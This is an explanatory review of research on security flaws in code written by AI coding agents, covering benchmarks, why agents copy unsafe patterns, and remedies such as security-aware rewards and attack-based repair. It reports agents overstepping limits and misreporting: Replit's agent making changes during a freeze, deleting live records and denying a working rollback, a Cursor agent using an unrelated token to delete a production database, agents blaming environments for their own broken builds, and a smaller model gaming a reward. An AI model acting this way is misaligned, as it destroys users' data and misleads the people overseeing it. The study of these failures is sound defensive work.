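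Every model failed a task on information exposure. Syft, a tool that lists the components of software, has a key and a password among its settings, and it can print those settings in its reports. The agents had to write the nine lines that define this group of settings. They all copied the style of the neighbouring settings, which Syft prints in full, so the password appeared in the reports too. The fix only marks the key and the password as not for printing. Claude Fable 5 ran the program to check its work, saw these settings in the output, and reported this as a sign that the code was correct.

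According to Wu and colleagues, these results show that agents often include a defence specific to the lines they are writing, such as checking that a list isn't empty, but rarely one that depends on an unstated rule, such as who may see a password.

### An unsafe YAML loader

Another scenario comes from a Java program that stores configuration settings. The agents had to write the part that exports settings as a ZIP archive and imports them again. The archive contains files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The program had to turn each file into a set of names and values, and the agents could choose how to do this.

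The program reads uploaded settings files with a YAML library's default loader. If a file contains a tag that names a Java class, the loader creates an object of that class. An uploaded file can therefore make the server do things unrelated to settings. The library's safe loader rejects such tags and reads ordinary settings in the same way.

Kimi-K3 worked on this task for about 19 minutes. It read eleven other files in the project, wrote and compiled a 207-line class, and then wrote a test program. While running that program, it found that a corrupt archive would import nothing and still report success. It fixed this, expanded its tests to 33 checks and finished once they all passed.

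Kimi-K3's code also passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but it used the default loader and failed all four security tests. Three of the hostile files made the server create a new file, and the fourth made it contact another machine. Kimi-K3's 33 checks had covered damaged input but no hostile input. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the same loader and failed the same tests, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe loader and passed every test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version never compiled because it called a method that doesn't exist. The agent had blamed the failed build on the lack of a network connection and declared the file complete after rereading it.

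### How each model tends to fail

The security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model, 120 in all, and looked for the cause of each failure. Kimi-K3 usually implemented what the instructions listed and left out everything else. When its own tests produced a suspicious result, it sometimes treated the test as too strict. GLM-5.3 tended to allow anything the instructions didn't forbid, and wrote some security checks that the program never called.

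GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 copied it word for word more often than any other model. This fits the evidence that models learn habits from flawed code in their training data, and it means a model's familiarity with a well-known project can make its code less secure. Some of Claude Fable 5's other attempts failed because Anthropic's content safeguards rejected them.

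DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gaps in basic defences and often attributed failed builds to the environment. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's failures came from code that froze or ran far too slowly. These descriptions are rough because they are based on only 20 failures per model, picked from one benchmark.

### What a reminder changes

The original instructions never mentioned security, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether asking for secure code would fix the problem. They reran four of the models on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence asking for an implementation that was functional, secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

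| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | With it | Vulnerable share of working code with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | 73% |

Three of the four models gained 15 to 22 percentage points from one sentence, with almost no change in their functional pass rates. This large gain shows that the models could have avoided many of the flaws in the main test. But about half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions were still vulnerable, and information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest-scoring categories.

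Reminders did less in SusVibes, where the standard prompt already included a general one. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger reminders with Claude 4 Sonnet. When they had the agent list the likely types of flaw before writing code, its joint pass rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional pass rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When they told it exactly which type of flaw to avoid, the joint rate was 15.1% and the functional rate was 55.4%, so 73% of the working solutions were still vulnerable. Claude 4 Sonnet is much older than the models in LSCBench, and current models may use such a hint better.

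### Far better results on short tasks

A second paper from October 2026, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), reports much more favourable results. It tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks from CWEval, a benchmark of single functions in five languages. The agent's code passed the functional tests 94.2% of the time and both the functional and security tests 86.7% of the time, so about 8% of its working code was vulnerable.

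The failures were concentrated in a few tasks. In five runs, the agent's code for six of the 48 tasks never passed both sets of tests, so running the agent again would not have helped with those.

Al Mamun and Uddin also tried a prompt that asked for secure code. The vulnerable share of working code fell from 8% to about 1%, but the functional pass rate dropped to 88.8%. The increase in broken programs mostly offset the decrease in vulnerable ones, so the joint pass rate barely changed, at 87.9%.

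One CWEval task illustrates this trade-off. It asks for a function that puts a user-supplied value in a web response header. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, stored the value unchanged, so an attacker could use a line break to add their own header lines. With descriptions of common flaws in its prompt, the same model usually blocked the attack, and a benchmark that ran only security tests would have recorded an improvement. But most of the functions it wrote now accepted only a single language code, such as the one for American English, and rejected the ordinary list of preferred languages that a browser sends.

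SecGent, the paper's main subject, picks the CWE entries most relevant to a task, gives them to the model, and writes functional and security tests before the model writes any code. When the code fails, the model gets up to two chances to repair it. With Sonnet 5.5, SecGent reached a joint pass rate of 93.3% on the same 48 tasks.

Model quality matters on tasks of this size. Given only the task description, four smaller open models wrote working code that was vulnerable 29% of the time. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 5.5 did so about 4% of the time across all 119 CWEval tasks.

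### Veracode's figures

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested new models several times since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a benchmark of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function, and Veracode's own static analysis tool checks the result for the flaw in question.

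The average pass rate was about 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), which covered the summer. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol both had the highest pass rate, at 73%.

Pass rates vary widely around the average, depending on the flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a software developer's analysis of the October results, lists pass rates of 87.4% for avoiding weak cryptography and 83.7% for avoiding SQL injection. The rate was 18% for cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a visitor's text in a way that makes browsers run it as code, and 12.6% for log injection, where a user's input can forge entries in a program's records. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding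 tasks* gives the four rates in Veracode's 2025 report as 85.6%, 80.4%, 13.5% and 12%, so each has since risen by less than five points.

This makes the rise in the overall average hard to explain. Vonk noticed that the four October rates average only 50.4%, well below the published 62%, and found no explanation in what Veracode had published. If the October round kept the earlier design, with equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, the two figures should match. The rates Vonk gives for July average 49%, against a published 56%. Averaging the rates for individual flaws therefore gives a gain of about one point since July, compared with six points in the published averages. Part of the gain may also come from changes to the list of models, which grew from 11 to 18.

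Veracode's announcement of a record score gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Measured from that score, the best result has risen by one point in a year.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. As Vonk points out, Veracode concluded in its October post that a mid-priced model combined with its scanner beats a top model without a scanner. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Veracode also published good news about models it doesn't sell. But outsiders can't check the average without knowing how the company calculated it.

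### Why the figures differ so much

In studies that tested generated code for both functionality and security, the highest reported share of working code that was vulnerable is at least nine times the lowest.

| Test | Typical length of the code | Functional | Joint | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 175 lines | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
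| LSCBench, GPT-5.6-Sol | 155 to 4,120 lines | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6-Sol with reminder | 155 to 4,120 lines | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |
| CWEval, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code | about 10 lines | 94.2% | 86.7% | 8% |
| CWEval, the same with a security prompt | about 10 lines | 88.8% | 87.9% | 1% |

The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of this. LSCBench and SusVibes start from places where a human programmer made a serious mistake. Wu and colleagues then ranked the CVE scenarios by the size of the repair and of the project, and took the hardest ones in each language, so their 72% failure rate is for a deliberately difficult set. CWEval's tasks are short, and an experienced programmer may well recognise the danger in each from its description.

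The average rate in Veracode's benchmark depends heavily on which flaws it covers, even when the models and their code stay the same. The October rates would average about 86% if the benchmark covered only weak cryptography and SQL injection, but 15% if it covered only cross-site scripting and log injection.

How hard a type of flaw is to avoid also depends on the task. In Veracode's test, models avoid SQL injection far more often than cross-site scripting. In LSCBench the order is reversed, with only 24% of working solutions secure on SQL injection tasks and 35% on cross-site scripting tasks. These rates are imprecise because LSCBench has just eight SQL injection scenarios and six for cross-site scripting, but sampling error can't plausibly explain the drop in SQL injection from 84% in Veracode's test to 24% in LSCBench. A function that looks up one customer is a standard exercise with a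 well-known safe solution. In a large project, the dangerous text may come from elsewhere in the program, in a form that a placeholder can't handle, such as a column name.

The wording of the task also matters, as the reminder experiment shows, and it may have a subtler effect in LSCBench. An AI agent, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote the instructions while looking at the vulnerable version of each project. Reviewers then removed any requirement that only the vulnerable version could meet, but some of the phrasing could still lead an agent towards the original design. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the six models tested, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes it. Its third place in the results does not suggest that it benefited.

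LSCBench offers little support for the idea that longer code is more often insecure because it leaves more room for mistakes. Wu and colleagues write that joint pass rates held steady or rose from the smallest tasks to the largest for every model, but their detailed results show a fall for three of the six. The largest fall was DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, from 22.7% to 16.0%. These falls came from code that didn't work. Among working solutions, the secure share rose for five models, including from 21% to 36% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and fell by about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the surrounding code, which was written to fit the vulnerable version, while an agent building a whole module can choose a safer design.

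A joint pass rate can also be low mainly because the code doesn't work. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models 307 tasks as plain descriptions, without even a function name. The strongest model stayed below 15% on the joint measure in every language. But the best functional pass rate in Python was only about 39%, so most attempts in that language failed regardless of security.

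Studies also differ in how they decide that code is insecure. LSCBench attacks the running program, Veracode's static analysis tool examines the program's text, and Patir and colleagues had a language model examine a record of what the program did. These methods can give different results for the same code. In one example from Patir and colleagues, two programs receive a forbidden file path and both return nothing. The record shows that one refused the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed only because it wasn't there. An attack-based test that checks only the output would pass both. Static analysis errors can also make a pass rate too high or too low.

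Most of these benchmarks also test for only one particular flaw in each task. A solution counts as secure on LSCBench if it resists attacks on the vulnerability that the original project had, but it may have others that the tests don't cover. If the tests are sound, 72% is therefore the minimum share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions on these tasks that have any flaw. The same is true of the 8% on CWEval.

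### The rate in everyday use

None of these benchmarks measures how often working generated code is insecure in everyday use, because they include only tasks where a known type of flaw is possible. Many ordinary requests, such as changing the colour of a button or renaming a column in a private spreadsheet, give an attacker nothing to exploit. To measure the everyday rate, researchers would need a random sample of people's requests, the code they kept, and enough knowledge of where it runs to tell whether an attacker could reach any flaws.

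Without that, even the order of magnitude is uncertain. Suppose one request in 20 resembles an LSCBench task and the others carry no risk. At GPT-5.6-Sol's rate, about 3.6% of its working answers would be vulnerable. If flaws occur independently, a project made from 20 working answers would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one flaw. If only one request in 200 resembles an LSCBench task, the chance falls to about 7%.

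The benchmarks also can't show whether models write less secure code than people do. LSCBench and SusVibes include only tasks for which the original programmers wrote insecure code.

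## Why do models write flaws they can recognise?

The reminder test on LSCBench showed that models can avoid many of the flaws they write. There are several possible reasons they don't do so unprompted. A model may not have learned the relevant security rule, or it may have learned the rule but not apply it. It may imitate unsafe code elsewhere in the project. Its training may also have rewarded it only for passing functional tests. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same flaw.

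### What models know about secure coding

If models lacked security knowledge, they should do badly on questions about it. Patir, Guo and colleagues (June 2026), the group that built DUALGAUGE, tested this in *SoK*. They took 456 rules from published guides for programmers, covering web applications, C and C++, and used a language model to turn them into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. Some questions were about a rule's content or why breaking it creates a vulnerability, and others were about how to apply it or whether it applies in a given situation.

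They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and two versions of the Alibaba model with extra security training. All four averaged 94% to 97% on the web rules and 86% to 91% on the C and C++ rules. On the C and C++ rules, they did worst on the "why" questions. In a hand check of 100 questions, 93 of the official answers were right, so the web scores are about as high as this test can measure.

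The same models did far worse when writing code. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini had a joint pass rate of 60.5% on CWEval's short functions and 34.2% on BaxBench's web applications. Qwen2.5-14B's rates were 41.2% and 3.8%. Across all the models and methods in the study, the joint pass rate averaged 47.9 points below the knowledge score on CWEval and 72.9 points below it on BaxBench.

These gaps are hard to interpret, because answering a question correctly is much easier than building a whole application without a mistake. Much of the shortfall is also unrelated to security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini failed 65.8% of the BaxBench tasks. In 47.4% of all tasks the application didn't work, and in another 18.4% it worked but was vulnerable.

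Patir and colleagues also compared ten models and found that those that knew more about security tended to write more code that both worked and was secure. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures put the models in the same order, was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench. But the correlation depends heavily on the three models with the lowest knowledge scores. Among the seven that scored above 90%, it is only about 0.14 on CWEval. GPT-5-Nano and Qwen2.5-14B had almost identical knowledge scores, 90.5% and 90.6%, yet the share of their BaxBench code that both worked and was secure was 34.9% and 3.8%. A model that knows very little about security will probably write insecure code, but beyond a certain level, knowing more seems to make little difference.

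Running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as an agent, with access to files and a command line, made more difference. Its joint pass rate on CWEval rose from 60.5% to 91.6%, and the share of its working code that was vulnerable fell from 29% to 5%, although it received no additional security rules or attack results. On BaxBench the joint rate rose only to 41.8%.

### Four outcomes for working code

To find out what happens to this knowledge, Patir and colleagues looked for the expected defence in each working program. They had language models list the rules that would block each attack in the benchmarks, then judge whether the code followed them. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the code was judged to follow the rules and whether the attack succeeded.

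| Outcome | Expected defence | Attack blocked? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure by the expected defence | Present | Yes | The program passes a username and password to the database as separate parameters |
| Secure by other means | Absent | Yes | The program checks that a file path stays inside the right folder, though the rules called for a different check |
| Compliant but vulnerable | Present | No | The program checks a value for a web header, but lets through the line breaks an attacker needs |
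| Defence absent | Absent | No | The program puts a visitor's text straight into a web page |

The first outcome was the most common. The second occurred 1,100 times and the third 287 times, counting each attack on each program separately. The second mostly reflects gaps in the list of accepted defences. Some cases are also in the wrong row, because the judging models were right only about 82% of the time.

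Both vulnerable examples came from SafeCoder, one of the versions of Qwen2.5-14B with extra security training. In the header example, the model followed the general rule to check input, but it tested whether the value was valid UTF-8 text, and line breaks pass that test. It may have lacked specific knowledge that questions about general rules don't test. In the web page example, the model could explain the rule about making a visitor's text harmless, but it made no attempt to follow the rule in its code.

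Something similar may happen inside a model. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) collected safe and vulnerable answers to the same requests from Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on the model's hidden states told the two apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. They then switched off individual attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and measured whether the model's preference for the safe answer changed. The heads where a probe could most easily distinguish safe from vulnerable answers were no more likely than other heads to affect that preference.

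This fits the bracket experiment, in which models held information they didn't use. However, the probes read hidden states averaged over a whole answer, so they may have detected only which functions the finished code called, rather than any recognition that one of them was dangerous.

### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

Imitation is easier to test because researchers can change the surrounding code while keeping the task the same. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that did this.

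The first had 96 tasks, made from 24 web services in each of four programming frameworks. An agent had to add a new service to a project that was either empty or contained up to five finished ones. The new service didn't depend on the others, and the prompt didn't mention them. The researchers prepared a safe and an unsafe version of every existing service, and both versions passed the functional tests. They then ran functional tests and attacks on the agent's code.

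The joint pass rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower in projects with unsafe services than in an empty project. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM-5.3. Safe services raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points, so the average difference between projects with safe and unsafe services was 7.8 points. GPT-5.6-Sol had the largest difference, at 12.5 points.

For the second experiment, Sun and colleagues made 20 pairs of tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, they removed code from a place where programmers had once made a memory error and gave the agent a short description of what the missing code should do. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project followed a safe or an unsafe pattern.

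One pair comes from OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file's location from its parent folder's location and a two-byte identifier. Another source file in the project did almost the same job. GPT-5.6-Sol included a length check when that source file had one, but left it out when that source file lacked it, and the known attack then worked.

The five agents' average success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower beside unsafe code than beside safe code. The smallest drop was 25 points, and the largest was GPT-5.6-Sol's, from 91% to 42%.

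The right comparison for this 35.4-point gap is the 7.8 points from the first experiment, because the 3.4-point figure uses an empty project as its baseline. The effect is still much larger in C and C++, probably because the agent had to read the surrounding code to do the task. The researchers also chose places where the project contained very similar code to copy. A solution counted as successful if the project compiled and one known attack failed, so these rates are weak evidence of whether the code did its job. That weakness applies to both versions of each pair, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

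Further tests suggest that agents are most likely imitating specific patterns. Existing web services had little consistent effect when they contained only flaws that couldn't occur in the new one, so agents don't seem to write worse code just because a project is generally insecure. Increasing the number of relevant services from one to five strengthened the effect.

Instructions also changed the size of the gap. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened it in C and C++ to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general security reminder, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded every time beside safe code but only 68% of the time beside unsafe code. In the web tasks, safe examples helped less when agents were warned about bugs than when they were told to follow the project's style. The agents seemed to rely less on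 all the existing code instead of rejecting only the unsafe parts.

OpenAI researchers found an early form of this in 2021 with the original Codex, a language model that shares its name with the company's later agent. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Mark Chen and colleagues gave the model prompts containing code with subtle bugs. It wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. This gap grew with model size.

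The effect may come from pretraining. A file that already contains mistakes is more likely to contain others, so a model that predicts the rest of the file well will tend to predict more mistakes. A larger model may be better at picking up this pattern. Today's agents have had far more training in following instructions than Codex had, but Sun and colleagues' results show that the effect persists.

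### Can an agent explain its own mistake?

Sun and colleagues also questioned three agents, GLM-5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written. They asked each agent to review its work for bugs in one copy of the conversation, and to explain why it had written the code that way in another. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of the reviews. In 76.5% of the explanations, they said they had followed another part of the project, and that part contained a similar flaw.

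The agents rarely raised the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages on vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

The 69.9% doesn't show that the agents can reliably tell safe code from unsafe code, because the question suggests there may be a bug and Sun and colleagues asked it only about code that had one. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured both missed flaws and false alarms for an older model, GPT-5.2, on CWEval. Given only the source code, the model flagged 72% of the vulnerable cases as insecure, but also 50% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring an agent to name the particular flaw, so many of their cases probably do show real recognition. Even so, an agent that flagged these flaws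 while writing might also have flagged plenty of sound code.

The agents' explanations are weaker evidence. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and by then the conversation includes the files it has read. It can cite a similar function in one of those files as a plausible reason for what it wrote, whether or not that function affected the code.

There is also evidence from other settings that stated reasoning can be misleading. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that models' explanations can systematically misstate what caused an answer. In the *Décalage* experiment, four small models explained their reasoning and then wrote C++ functions. Asking for secure code raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%. But in at least half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned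 a check, a keyword search found no check in the code. The search was crude and the models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the rate may be quite different for large agents.

The paired tasks are better evidence here than anything the agents said. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 58% of the time when the surrounding code was unsafe and 9% when it was safe, so safer surrounding code would have prevented about five in six of the failures in the first group. The other agents' explanations are consistent with the experiment, which is a good reason to believe them, but without it they would be little more than a suggestion of what to test.

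### What training rewards

After pretraining, developers can train a code model further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, software gives each one a score, or reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward depends only on functional tests with ordinary surnames, the shop's joined query and the parameterised query get the same score, so training doesn't favour the safe one.

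Le and colleagues added security to the reward when they trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

```
reward = 0.5 × share of functional tests passed + 0.5 × security score
```

They compared several ways of calculating the security score, then measured the joint pass rate with tests not used in training.

| Source of the security score | Joint pass rate, 3 billion parameters | Joint pass rate, 7 billion parameters |
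|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| A model trained to score code security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Attacks on the running program | 49.3% | 68.7% |

The reward rose in every case. But when the smaller model trained with either of the first two scores, its joint pass rate eventually began to fall while its reward kept rising. It was earning higher scores while writing secure, working code less often.

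The experiment shows that the choice of reward strongly affects how secure the code is. But Le and colleagues didn't train a comparison model rewarded for functional tests alone, so we can't tell how many flaws that reward causes. Blaming it is therefore plausible but largely untested, while imitation has direct experimental support. Ignorance of the general rules explains little in strong models, though they may lack more specific knowledge.

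### Adding security to the prompt

The easiest remedy is to add a reminder, a list of rules or some examples to the prompt. Patir and colleagues tried two such methods with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval. They either gave the model a general instruction to write secure code or had it criticise its own code and then rewrite it.

| Method | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
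|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 84.9% | 60.5% | 29% |
| Security instruction | 82.4% | 72.3% | 12% |
| Self-criticism and rewriting | 59.7% | 57.1% | 4% |

The instruction helped considerably and had little downside. Self-criticism produced the safest working code but broke so many programs that the share that both worked and were secure fell slightly. In one task, the model replaced the required encryption method with a more secure one, so the code no longer worked with the rest of the program.

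More specific advice isn't necessarily better. When Patir and colleagues gave models the exact rules relevant to each task, the share of working code that was secure rose by 12.4 points on average compared with the plain prompt, but the joint pass rate fell by 1.1 points because more programs failed their functional tests. Al Mamun and Uddin saw a similar trade-off when they gave four open models descriptions of the relevant flaws.

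### Changing the model

Training can make secure coding a model's default, so users don't have to ask for it. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a targeted form of this called model editing, which changes only a small subset of a model's parameters. The researchers used 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions to edit open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

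Editing often raised the share of secure completions, as measured by static analysis, by 15% to 25% for the types of flaw in the 710 pairs. The improvement carried over less reliably to 17 other types. Editing also made the models worse at ordinary programming, so the researchers added a second round of training, a method they call SafeEdit. SafeEdit raised the functional pass rate on HumanEval by 12 to 16 points over the best editing method and kept most of the security gain.

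Retraining on secure examples can also have side effects within the code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining removed more weaknesses than any of three prompting methods. But some of the fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in the code that was supposed to check the input.

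Models rewarded only for security can learn to write no code at all, since an empty answer is always secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, quotes this finding from the developers of a model called PurpCode.

### Controlling the code as the model writes it

Other methods leave the model's parameters alone and intervene while it generates code, for example by blocking or discouraging particular tokens. This is difficult with a model that writes from left to right. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that a half-written program can't yet be judged insecure if it hasn't made a user's input safe, because it may still do so further down.

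Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a different kind of model in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with a blank for every token and fills in the blanks over many steps, so a rough draft of the whole program exists early on. At selected steps, a static analysis tool searches the draft for vulnerabilities. The software then blanks out the suspicious parts, adds a hint about the problem and lets the model fill them in again.

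The method reached a joint pass rate of 34.3% on CWEval, compared with 12.0% for the best earlier diffusion method. This measure counts only working code, so any programs that the security step broke count as failures. But the 34.3% rate is still below the 41.2% that Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, reached without help in Patir and colleagues' tests.

Yan and Yao tried to make a model write safer code by changing its internal activations. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for safe and vulnerable answers, and added it to the output of the attention heads that had affected the model's preference. In tasks that involved turning stored data back into live objects, this cut the vulnerable share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 65% to 20%, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 55%. On code injection tasks, the share of correct answers fell much more, from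 25% to 10%.

Adding a second push, towards correct code, gave the best result in the study. On the stored-data tasks, static analysis found no vulnerable answers, and the correct share rose to 94%. But on tasks involving file paths, the vulnerable share fell only from 33% to 30%, while the correct share fell from 73% to 61%. Yan and Yao chose the strength of each push using the same questions they report results for, so these are best-case figures. When they chose the settings on separate data, the method still improved the combined score for four of the five types of flaw.

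### Repairing code after an attack

The remaining approach is to test the code after the model has finished and send back any problems for it to fix. Le and colleagues built a system called FALCON that does this, using a language model to write scripts that attack the code with hostile input. FALCON discards scripts that fake a successful attack, for instance by replacing the function they are supposed to test. It runs the others in an isolated environment and records what the program does. It then uses fixed rules to check whether the recorded behaviour is a security violation, and a language model for unclear cases. If it finds a violation, it sends the coding model the input, the record and the reason, and the model tries again.

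FALCON raised GPT-5.4-mini's joint pass rate on CWEval from 61.3% to 86.6% in five rounds. Le and colleagues also ran five rounds with each of three other sources of feedback, and the results on the hidden tests were very different.

| Source of feedback | Rise in code the source itself judged secure | Change in joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Static analysis | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
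| A language model reading the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Tests written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

When a language model read the code and suggested fixes, it approved more and more of the programs, but they did no better on hidden tests. This limits the benefit of asking a model to review its work, even if it can identify many flaws. Programs are easier to judge after seeing what they did under attack. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 classified 88% of cases correctly from records of running programs, against 61% from source code.

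Repair also preserved functionality better than most other remedies, though it takes extra time and computing power. The gains were smaller on large projects. Le and colleagues added FALCON to three coding agents and tested them on SusVibes. With GPT-5.4, the average functional pass rate rose from 68.8% to 71.0%, and the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. About three-quarters of the tasks still did not meet that standard after up to five rounds of attack and repair.

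## When do coding agents damage systems on their own?

FALCON could reject a vulnerable program and request another because the first one had run only in an isolated environment. A coding agent connected to a live system, however, can run a command that deletes a company's customer records before anyone reads the output.

A user can require approval for every command, but one turn can contain hundreds, which is a strong reason to let them run unattended. Reading them may not help much either, because a deletion, like the clean-up script with its empty variable, can make sense for the system the agent seems to be working on and be disastrous for the one it is connected to. In two well-known accidents, at Replit and PocketOS, a development agent could reach live data.

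### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an application there. SaaStr later published an account of what went wrong.

The development and live versions of the application shared one database, though Lemkin had assumed each had its own. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, Lemkin repeatedly told the agent to leave the code alone, eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. When some of its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

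Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, wouldn't work. That was false, and Lemkin got the data back. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which alone could explain the wrong answer.

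Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database, and wrote that this should never be possible. The eleven warnings, the empty queries and the agent's statements rest on Lemkin's account, as does the allegation that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports about its tests.

### PocketOS, April 2026

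PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

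The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found credentials that didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. This required an API token, a kind of password that programs send with their requests. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

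The agent then sent Railway one request to delete the volume, which held the production database. Railway's system removed the volume and its backups in nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

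Railway's version of events, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. The token gave access to the whole account, and the deletion took effect at once. Someone deleting the same volume from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Crane's original post, which reported three months of missing bookings, predates the recovery.

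Crane writes that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, such as tokens for a single project, and concedes that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because a project token limits where a program can act but not necessarily what it can do there. A token for managing a live site's web address has to reach the live project, so even a project token might have allowed this deletion.

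Railway could see the request that reached its servers, but not the agent's earlier work, which took place on PocketOS's side. Crane is therefore the main source for the routine job, the search for a token and the agent's instructions. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error | Ran destructive commands during a freeze, then gave false advice about recovery | Deleted a volume without checking what it held, using a token meant for another job |
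| Access | Development sessions could change live data | The token covered the whole Railway account |
| Confirmation | The freeze was only a written instruction | Railway's API deleted the volume at once |
| Backups | The rollback worked, although the agent denied it | The volume's own backups became unavailable, but Railway could still recover the data |

Neither agent's error would have done much harm without the faults in the table's other rows. If the Replit agent had been working on a separate development database, its commands would have deleted only some of Lemkin's test records. The agents were still partly to blame, because a programmer with a staging problem would probably not have searched unrelated files for a password and used it to delete something.

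### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane published the reply as a written confession. Replit's agent similarly apologized and wrote that it had panicked.

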